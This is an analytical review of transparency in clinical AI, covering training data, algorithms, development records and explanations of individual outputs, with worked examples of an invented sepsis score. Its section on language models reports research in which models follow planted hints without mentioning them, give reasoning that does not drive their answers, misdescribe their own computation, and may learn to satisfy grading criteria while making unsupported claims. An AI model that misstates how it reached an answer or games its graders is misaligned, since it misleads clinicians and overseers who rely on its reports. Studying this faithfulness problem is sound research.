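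Kleinberg and colleagues admit that vendors will resist to protect trade secrets, and that storage could be costly for systems that retrain constantly. They also admit that outsiders often have to trust that the developer has not looked at the hold-out set. They are probably too confident that the finished model follows almost mechanically from the stored choices. Training a neural network usually involves some randomness, so a rerun may match the original's overall accuracy but give some patients different scores.

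A developer can also tidy its records afterwards, leaving out failed attempts and inventing good reasons for arbitrary choices. Software that records each step as it happens makes this harder. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, the AI Product Passport, developed as part of a European project on heart failure. It stores the provenance of data and models, meaning their origins and the changes people made to them. The record has separate entries for the study's aims, the datasets and every change to them, the training settings, the test results, and the place where the model runs. An audit log shows who created, changed or deleted each entry, and when. The developer can digitally sign the record and export it in a format that other software can read.

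The signature can prove that nobody has altered the document since the developer signed it, but not that the document was true at the time. If a team tries 19 models on another computer and enters only the twentieth, the log will show no trace of the others. Entries about ethics, known biases and limitations are written answers to questions, so they depend on the frankness of the person answering. Provenance software therefore provides good evidence of the order of recorded events, but weak evidence of anything done outside it.

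Length is the easiest objection to address. A nurse will not read 52 answers, and a hospital committee may not either. Sinaci and colleagues let developers produce versions of the passport for different readers, and asked 21 workshop participants what each version should contain. TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item list for abstracts. A committee short of time could start with the label and the reason for choosing it, since a mismatch there can make the rest irrelevant. Auditors still need the full record to follow up suspicious answers.

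### Prompts, fine-tuning and human raters

The same questions apply to a language model that drafts replies to patients. Its vendor writes a prompt, which is the model's standing instructions. An instruction to keep replies short might make the model leave out a warning about side effects. The vendor may also try 40 versions of the prompt on the same 200 test messages and report the best result, which creates the same problem as trying 20 sepsis models. A useful record would include the final prompt, the number of versions tried, and results on messages the vendor did not use to choose the prompt.

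Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired output. If the examples are replies that clinicians actually sent, the model will tend to learn the clinicians' habits, including the habits of those who were rushed. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model that learns to predict human judgments also learns the biases in them. The vendor should disclose who wrote the examples, how it selected them, and whether anyone checked that they were medically correct.

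Developers also pay people to rate or compare a model's answers, and then train the model to produce answers that raters prefer. This is another choice of label, because the ratings stand in for the correct and safe answers a hospital wants. Raters with no clinical training may prefer a warm, fluent answer with the wrong dose to a blunt one with the right dose. Ratings usually match correctness and safety, as cost usually matches need, and the harm comes from the cases where they don't.

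*Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* gives an example of what to disclose about raters, although its task was much simpler than judging replies. Five doctors labeled 300 hospital notes, and the paper states their specialties and ranks. It also prints the question they answered, which was whether the note's writer believed the patient was getting better, getting worse or neither, or gave no indication. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the doctors agreed. They found clinicians very hard to recruit because of their workload, and a company that needs ratings of many thousands of answers would have much more difficulty recruiting them.

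A vendor that builds on another company's model may know nothing about the raters who shaped it. Rerunning the training, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, is also too expensive for the largest models. An auditor could rerun the vendor's fine-tuning if the vendor has kept the examples and the exact version of the model it started from. The auditor could also ask independent clinicians to rate a sample of the same answers.

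### What outsiders can verify

A clinician who knows that a high score means "likely to be expensive" can check whether that label suits her decision, and can look for sick patients who have low costs because they rarely see a doctor. Clinical judgment alone may not correct a bad label. Of the patients enrolled in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. Although doctors had seen information from the patients' records, the share of Black patients enrolled stayed close to what the scores alone would have produced.

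Regulators and auditors can verify much more if the developer has kept its materials. They can count the exclusions again, compare the published results with the registered plan, and retrain the model with another label. They can also have new clinicians label a sample of cases and measure their agreement with the original labels. These checks test the recorded choices directly, so they don't depend on the developer's account of its motives.

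No one can verify that a record of experiments is complete, because an experiment that left no trace looks the same as one that never happened. An auditor can partly get around this problem by testing the model on patients who came to the hospital after the developer had finalized the model and its threshold. The developer could not have used those patients to choose among versions of the model, however many it tried.

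## Outcome transparency

Weiner and colleagues define outcome transparency as an explanation of how a tool generates its results. A nurse needs this explanation to understand why one patient's sepsis score has just jumped from 20 to 70. She could not learn the reason from a complete record of how the developer built the model.

### Three meanings of "outcome"

Other writers use similar words for different things. Seymour probably used "transparent outcomes" to mean the pattern of outputs across many people. An auditor could check this pattern using logs like those Ahmed and colleagues recommend, for example to see whether a tool scores equally sick men and women differently.

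In medicine, though, an outcome is usually what happens to the patient. A hospital would be transparent about outcomes in this sense if it published how many patients died of sepsis before and after it switched on a sepsis alert. Bakumenko and colleagues advise developers to prepare for this before release by building in a way to record a tool's inputs, its predictions and the true clinical outcomes.

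A tool can offer any one of these without the others. An alert might come with an explanation of every score even though nobody has checked the scores for bias or counted deaths. A hospital could also show that deaths fell after it installed a tool whose scores nobody can explain. Keeping "outcome transparency" for the explanation of an output, as Weiner and colleagues do, helps avoid confusion. The other two can be called an audit of outputs and a report of clinical outcomes.

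### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution explains an output by dividing it among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a sepsis score uses only lactate, in millimoles per liter, and heart rate, in beats per minute:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.3 × (heart rate − 80)/10

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of sepsis, which are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability of sepsis, and higher values mean a higher probability. The table compares one patient with the average patient.

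| | Lactate | Heart rate | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This patient | 4 | 110 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Average patient | 1.5 | 90 | −2.5 | 8% |
| Effect on log-odds | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 2.6 | |

Lactate accounts for 2.0 of the difference and heart rate for 0.6, so the screen could truthfully display "high score, mainly because of raised lactate".

For the same patient and model, the result depends on whom the patient is compared with. If the comparison were a typical intensive-care patient with a lactate of 3.5 and a heart rate of 90, lactate would account for only 0.4, and heart rate, still at 0.6, would become the main reason. A useful explanation therefore has to include the comparison patient.

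The division is also less clean in percentages, which most people find easier to read than log-odds. Raising lactate first takes the average patient's probability from 8% to 38%, and raising heart rate then takes it to 52%. In the opposite order, heart rate takes it from 8% to 13%, and lactate takes it from 13% to 52%. Lactate therefore adds 30 points if it is raised first and 39 if it is raised second. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over all possible orders, which gives lactate about 35 points and heart rate about 10.

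SHAP, a popular explanation method, applies this idea to any kind of model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes its result as each input's contribution to the difference between one prediction and an average baseline. The explanation is post hoc because a separate method computes it after the model produces its output. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so the software usually has to take shortcuts, and its answer may be approximate.

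Dividing the small score among its inputs describes the model exactly, but gives no evidence that the model is right. Lactate also rises after a seizure, so a patient who has just had one and has no infection would get the same score with the same explanation. The explanation would help to expose a large error. If a developer typed 3 instead of 0.3 as the weight for heart rate, heart rate would account for 6.0 of the score, which a clinician might find absurd. If the weight for lactate should have been 0.5 instead of 0.8, probably nobody would notice.

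Bakumenko and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what drives the model's output. If an explanation ranks lactate highly, masking the lactate value should change the score considerably. Changing the model's weights should change the explanation too. Bakumenko and colleagues also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical patients get similar ones. These tests are worth running because, in a study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

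Clinicians' approval of an explanation does not show that the score is correct. In the interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, and many felt that the charts matched their clinical experience, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A chart that ranks familiar risk factors in a familiar order will look right to a cardiologist even if the score is wrong for that patient.

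### Heat maps

The inputs for a scan are pixels, and a list of a million pixel contributions would be too long to use, so software colors the image to make a heat map. One common type, the saliency map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, with the brightest colors marking the largest changes.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that such a map shows which area of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area. A bright patch over the lower left lung could reflect pneumonia, a fold of skin or a heart monitor wire. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may take the patch as confirmation.

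*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artifacts that happened to coincide with disease in the training data. This can be useful, since a highlighted staple reveals that the model is using a shortcut. The map is much less helpful when the shortcut and the disease are in the same place. If dermatologists circle suspicious moles in pen and a model learns to respond to the ink, the highlighted area will also cover the mole, so the model will appear to be responding to the mole itself.

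Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many saliency methods produce explanations that don't depend on the underlying model. Explanations can also be more reliable for some cases than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that grades surgeons' skill from video and highlights the moments behind each grade. For needle handling, its highlights scored about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 for larger ones, on a measure where higher is better.

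In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons compared several kinds of explanation and rated saliency maps the least effective overall. One complained that the map showed the AI's area of focus but not its level of confidence. Others noted that the map concentrated on the obvious structures rather than the border areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

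### Experiments with clinicians

Explanations are supposed to protect clinicians from over-reliance, which means following a tool when it is wrong. Even experts can do this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers chose how many suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

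Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations of AI predictions help clinicians. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. About half, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

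Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each condition moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heat maps shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this would warn only someone who realized that pneumonia doesn't show up in bone. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even the top of that range would not undo the harm. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to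 understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

In most newer studies, the model's predictions helped clinicians more than its explanations did. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, 65 in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days when the model also displayed similar parts of images from its training data. The last improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations made participants slightly more confident, but some participants did worse with them, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with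 AI, and to only 88.5% when the researchers added heat maps.

Hatherley and colleagues cite one exception, a study by Julian Senoner and others in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should achieve.

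In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked them all to diagnose the same 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4. Of these three, one got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

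Part of that gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this restriction removes the cases where advice made the most difference. An analysis that adjusted for correctness still favored the reasoning.

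They attribute the benefit to radiologists being better able to spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time without it. They followed the top diagnosis on the ranked list 80.0% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning therefore led to much less over-reliance than the ranked list, but about as much as a diagnosis alone. It seems to have helped more by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice.

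### Are explanations a false hope?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against such methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that current explanations were unlikely to give clinicians trust, insight or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They warned against requiring explanations and advocated "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues) as a more direct way to achieve the same goals.

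Hatherley and colleagues review several arguments on this side. Post hoc methods only approximate how a model reached its output. Cynthia Rudin, who also led the study of COMPAS, argues that the explanations they produce must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. Explanations can also reassure people without informing them. In one study, placebo explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

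Rudin's argument is weaker for a single output than for a whole model. "Lactate 2.0, heart rate 0.6" is exactly right for the patient above, and it is much shorter than a description of how the score treats every patient. In a neural network, however, the effect of one input may depend on hundreds of others, and a short list has to leave out most of those dependencies.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model's workings. Scientists learn from simplified models they know are false. Doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, even though people often can't report accurately how they reached a judgment. In one experiment, explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, and a doctor with that ability has some understanding of the tool. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce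 over-reliance, such as requiring clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

The comparison with colleagues is only partly convincing. A doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and usually knows from experience how far to trust her, but can do neither with a heat map. The argument from usefulness is stronger, but it depends on experiments, and their results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, and two in which reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration into the workflow. Explanations sometimes help clinicians use a good model a little better, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians avoid a bad model's errors, which was Ghassemi and colleagues' main worry.

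### When a language model explains itself

A language model can explain its diagnosis by first writing out several steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought. This is easier to read than a heat map and resembles a doctor's notes. But the model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for reasoning to be faithful, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They also want the logic to be sound, but accept that an accurate account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad logic.

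*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

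They add that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. However, they calculated the rate of improvement only over the 8 to 14 questions that each model had first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

The other main experiment, which is more troubling, added a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. In a hospital, a referral letter that reads "probably viral" might have the same effect. The model could repeat the letter's diagnosis and justify it using only the patient's symptoms, so its output would look like an independent second opinion.

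In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed the clinical concepts that six models had cited in answers to 150 similar questions. Removal changed the answer for 23.3% of the concepts, or about 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. They call this difference a paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

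The low percentages in both studies may have a simpler explanation. Easy questions tend to contain several sufficient clues, so removing one changes nothing. If a question describes fever, a stiff neck and bacteria in the spinal fluid, a doctor would diagnose meningitis with or without the fever, and would still be right to cite the fever. Wrong answers are often unstable, so any change to the question might alter them. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how sensitive the output is, not what happens inside the model. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the unmentioned hints.

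Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, partly avoided this problem by checking the reasoning text as well as the answer. They changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one example, a small model still reasoned about the acute form. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

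Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Models could therefore usually keep that answer, but they should have taken the new information into account. A model can consider a detail without mentioning it, so Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the reasoning. This barely changed accuracy across 14 models. Most of the models had only 7 to 14 billion weights, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

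Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't drive the model's answer, and "unfaithful" only when it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful because an expert can check it. If a model writes that a lesion has a calcified rim, a radiologist can look for the rim, whether or not it influenced the model. Such checks may explain why step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial.

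Studies outside medicine have examined models' internal processing to find what caused their answers. Barez and colleagues describe one in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used a memorized pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compares a model's internal processing with its stated reasoning in this way.

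Researchers disagree about how bad the problem is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, including a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others. The scoring method can also matter, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates. However, Xu and colleagues got nearly the same result (74.3%) when a language model judged the reasoning by meaning instead of by matching words.

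A model's stated reasoning is too unreliable to prove how it reached an answer, but many medical researchers treat it as proof. Barez and colleagues reviewed 35 medical AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that used chains of thought, and found that the central claims of 14 depended on the reasoning being a true account.

### Citations

Some medical AI assistants cite guidelines or studies. A citation is easier to check than a chain of thought because the source exists outside the model. If a draft recommends 500 mg of a drug and cites a guideline, a clinician can look up the dose there. She also has to check that the dose suits her patient, since a dose that is correct for most adults may be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

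The model may have produced the dose from its training and attached the guideline afterwards. This matters less for a citation than for reasoning, because whether the guideline supports the dose doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. The greater risk is that a citation looks authoritative and nobody opens it. Training models to reason from medical evidence, as *FaithMed* (2026) does, doesn't remove that risk. *FaithMed* warns that these models may learn to satisfy the grading criteria while still making unsupported claims.

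### Checking an explanation

A clinician can check the facts in an explanation. If it lists a lactate of 4 as the reason for a high score, she can look up the result and may remember that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can also raise lactate. She can discount a finding of pneumonia if the heat map highlights only the shoulder. But she can't tell from one explanation whether it gives the tool's real reason, because an invented reason can look just as sensible. She also can't learn from it how often the tool is wrong.

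An auditor can often test faithfulness without seeing the model's weights. With access to the software, the auditor can mask the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, compare explanations for nearly identical patients, and insert misleading hints to see whether the stated reasons mention them. To check that the explanation changes when the weights change, the auditor needs the developer to supply the model or run the test under supervision.

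Only a trial with clinicians can show whether explanations improve decisions. The trial must include cases in which the tool is wrong, as Jabbour and colleagues' trial did, because if every output were correct, the most persuasive explanation would look like the best one.

An explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts badly. If the weight for lactate in the small sepsis score should have been 0.4 instead of 0.8, the division into 2.0 and 0.6 would still pass every test of faithfulness, but the patient's risk would be about 18% instead of the 52% on the screen. Finding this error requires comparing the scores with what happened to patients.

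## Whether one kind can replace the others

If comparing scores with what happened to patients can expose a wrong weight, a hospital might reasonably ask why it needs the four disclosures at all. Weiner and colleagues call them dimensions of transparency that together help with the black-box problem, but they don't argue that each one is necessary. An argument for that would go roughly as follows:

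1. A developer can make any three of the disclosures and omit the fourth.
2. Whichever one is missing, the gap can hide a fault that the other three don't reveal.
3. A hospital needs to be able to find all of these faults.
4. So it can't do without any of the four.

### Four versions of the sepsis alert

The invented sepsis alert can be used to test the first two premises. Suppose it uses the small score based on lactate and heart rate and fires when the probability of sepsis reaches 40%. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 110 has a 52% probability, so the alert fires. Each version below lacks one disclosure and has one fault.

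In the version without data disclosure, nearly all the training patients were under 60. Older people's hearts often speed up less during an infection, so the weight for heart rate works poorly for them. An 85-year-old with sepsis, a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 80 scores 31%, which doesn't trigger an alert. The formula shows how much heart rate counts, but not that the weight came from younger patients. The process record looks fine because the developer excluded nobody, and the explanation on the screen, "lactate raised, heart rate normal", is true.

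The version without algorithmic disclosure also uses the patient's insurance. Uninsured patients in the training data had fewer tests and therefore fewer recorded cases of sepsis, so the model subtracts 0.6 from an uninsured patient's log-odds. The patient who scored 52% would score 38% if she were uninsured. The screen lists only the two inputs that raised the score most, so it never shows insurance. The data disclosure gives the number of uninsured patients, but a reader can't tell from it that the model uses insurance.

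In the version without process disclosure, the developer labeled every hour of a sepsis patient's stay as "sepsis", including the hours after treatment began, so the alert learned partly to recognize patients whom doctors were already treating. Of its 40 correct alerts per 1,000 patients, 25 might come after the first dose of antibiotics, and staff would learn something new from only the other 15. Nobody could discover this from a table of patients, a formula or an explanation of one score.

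In the version without outcome disclosure, a bedside error can go unnoticed even when the developer's data, formula and records are all sound. For example, a nurse types a heart rate of 190 instead of 90 for a patient with a lactate of 1.5, and the probability jumps from 8% to 62%. The nurse would probably check the pulse again if the screen gave "heart rate 190" as the reason, but if it showed only "62%", the patient might get unnecessary antibiotics.

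The first two premises therefore hold for this alert, at least when the developer includes only what each disclosure requires. Invented cases can show that a fault could go undetected, but not how often real faults do. A hospital could also find three of these four faults by testing the alert, if it thought to check patients over 80, compare insured with uninsured patients, and note when staff gave the first antibiotics. The typing error is harder to find by testing, because if staff mistype the heart rate of one patient in 1,000, the mistakes can change the alert's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

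### Overlaps and dependencies

The four kinds of transparency overlap more than the argument suggests. When the developer of the care program tool used cost as a label for need, the costs were data, but the decision to predict them was part of the process. The insurance fault also falls under more than one kind, because a thorough process record would list the inputs that the developer considered. It doesn't matter to a hospital which heading an answer appears under, unless the people writing each document leave it out because they assume the other one covers it.

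When the formula is very short, algorithmic disclosure can in principle make outcome disclosure unnecessary, because anyone who has the weights and the patient's values can work out that heart rate produced the 62%. However, a busy nurse is unlikely to do so.

Some disclosures are also of little use on their own. An outsider needs access to the model, or at least to the software that runs it, to check whether an explanation is faithful. Readers of the 2009 kidney equation could see how large the race factor was, but needed data on measured kidney function to judge whether it was right.

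A full answer to one of the four transparency requirements may partly satisfy another, which weakens the case for having four separate ones. But the requirements also depend on each other, which is a reason to keep them all, because a hospital that gives up one disclosure loses some of the value of the others.

### Judging by results

In *The Racist Algorithm?*, Chander (2017) argues that results matter more than design when addressing discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. He thinks programmers are unlikely to write prejudice into their code, because much prejudice is unconscious and programming requires people to spell out each step. He thinks discrimination is more likely to enter through data from an unequal society. A neutral-looking program can then produce unequal results, and publishing the program may help its owner defend it.

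Chander therefore wants transparency of inputs and outputs, so that outsiders can check whether a group gets worse results than its relevant characteristics would justify. If it does, he says, they know enough to redesign the algorithm or distrust it. He models this approach on an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which job applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with African American-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan could show discrimination without knowing what employers were thinking.

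A hospital could test the insurance version of the sepsis alert in the same way, without seeing the formula, by submitting pairs of records that differed only in insurance and comparing the scores. But it would first have to know or guess that insurance was an input, so a list of inputs would still help.

Chander's argument is mainly about algorithmic transparency. He wants more openness about data, and he thinks people should be able to review any algorithm that plays a crucial part in a government decision. His worry that people will manipulate a published formula matters less in medicine, since patients can't easily fake a raised lactate. Seymour reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that modern models are too complex to understand, but this doesn't apply to a score with two inputs.

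Results can be hard to interpret too. Rudin and colleagues point out that competing definitions of fairness are largely incompatible. Suppose that 10% of the men and 5% of the women in a hospital have sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both. Among 1,000 men it raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 women it raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 30% are correct. One auditor could call the alert fair because it catches the same share of men and women with sepsis, while another could call it unfair because its alarms about women are more often wrong.

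Unequal results also don't show what needs fixing. If an alert misses more women than men, the developer may have chosen a poor label, trained the model on too few women, or left out an input that matters more for women. Chander is right that a hospital can stop using the alert without knowing the cause, but the developer needs to know it to repair the alert. An outsider who guesses at a hidden design can guess wrong, as Rudin and colleagues think ProPublica did with COMPAS.

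### The argument from aspirin

Another argument for relying on results begins with how little doctors know about many of the treatments they use. On this basis, several authors think that favoring interpretable tools may be a "lethal prejudice", because those tools may be less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to them in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces on it, but doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials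 showed that it did not.

On this view, if tests are better evidence than explanations in medicine, doctors should choose tools by their tested accuracy. Choosing a model because it is readable, even though it misses more cancers, would harm patients. Defenders of this view would limit each tool to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and would want trials that compare it with standard care on results that matter to patients.

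An example from Rich Caruana and colleagues seems to count against this view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma.

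Defenders of tested accuracy reply that the network's prediction was correct, since patients with asthma did die less often when they got the usual treatment. The prediction would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care. This is a good reply, but it makes process disclosure more important, because the hospital can't tell which use is safe unless it knows that the network was trained to predict death after usual treatment.

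Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept that medicine has long used poorly understood treatments, but they see two differences. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people. The vendor of a sepsis alert can say which label it chose, but no manufacturer could have told doctors how aspirin relieved pain when that was still unknown.

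Modern drugs also go through trials that many AI tools have never had. More than a third of the imaging products that Weiner and colleagues described had no validation on clinical data. A vendor therefore can't cite aspirin to defend an untested tool, though this doesn't refute the argument, which applies only to tested tools.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that clinicians may prefer an interpretable tool to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. Suppose a black box detects 90% of cases but clinicians act on only half of its correct warnings, while an interpretable tool detects 80% and they act on three-quarters. The first leads to treatment for 45% of cases and the second for 60%. Whether clinicians behave this way needs to be tested in experiments, and so far explanations have changed their decisions less than one might hope.

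### Reliability in place of transparency

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of when doctors may believe an unexplained result, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing the result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, she could trust a chemotherapy dose because the software that calculated it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

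Four signs of a tool's reliability come from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the tool's results with known solutions and experimental data, and they can run robustness checks to see whether a result reflects the problem or a quirk of the model. The other two signs are the tool's past successes and failures and the judgment of experts.

A track record helps separate reliability from luck. A tool that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting ten independent cases in a row right, while a tool that is right 70% of the time has under a 3% chance. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore about 21 times as likely from the better tool, provided the new patients resemble the old ones.

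Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can justify trust. A heat map that explains a diagnosis comes from a second algorithm, which a doctor usually can't follow either. If she needs a reason to trust the diagnosis, she also needs a reason to trust the heat map, and the same would be true of a third algorithm that explained the heat map. They conclude that transparency only shifts the need for trust from one algorithm to another. This is persuasive about explanations of complicated models, but a formula with two inputs doesn't need a second algorithm to explain it.

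They use "transparency" to mean making a model's inner workings interpretable to people. Even if their argument succeeded completely, it would show only that algorithmic and outcome transparency can be replaced. Reliabilism still needs data and process transparency, because nobody can judge a validation without knowing which patients and labels the developer used. *AI in Biomedicine* cites a review by Daneshjou and others, which found that the datasets behind skin disease algorithms often lacked good descriptions, verified diagnoses and diverse patients. High accuracy on such a dataset is weak evidence that a tool is reliable.

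Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about how much transparency they want to give up. They say that their theory does not require transparency, but also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, and Véliz and colleagues ask how the two claims fit together. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe reliabilism as "a genuine alternative to transparency". They then add that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, which is close to asking for data transparency.

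A reliable tool can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that learned from patients who lived near a toxic factory. It correctly classifies unclear scans from patients in the factory's zip code as serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the tool may still classify such scans that way, and some patients may have surgery for tumors that would never have harmed them. Those patients would recover, so each unnecessary operation would look like a success and improve the tool's track record.

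Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomized trial could reveal this overtreatment. A trial would be the best evidence, but a list of the tool's inputs could give doctors reason to suspect it much earlier. A doctor who knew that the tool used zip codes could have questioned its diagnoses when the factory closed.

### Deciding about one patient

Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief in an algorithm's result is enough to justify treatment. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle which is right.

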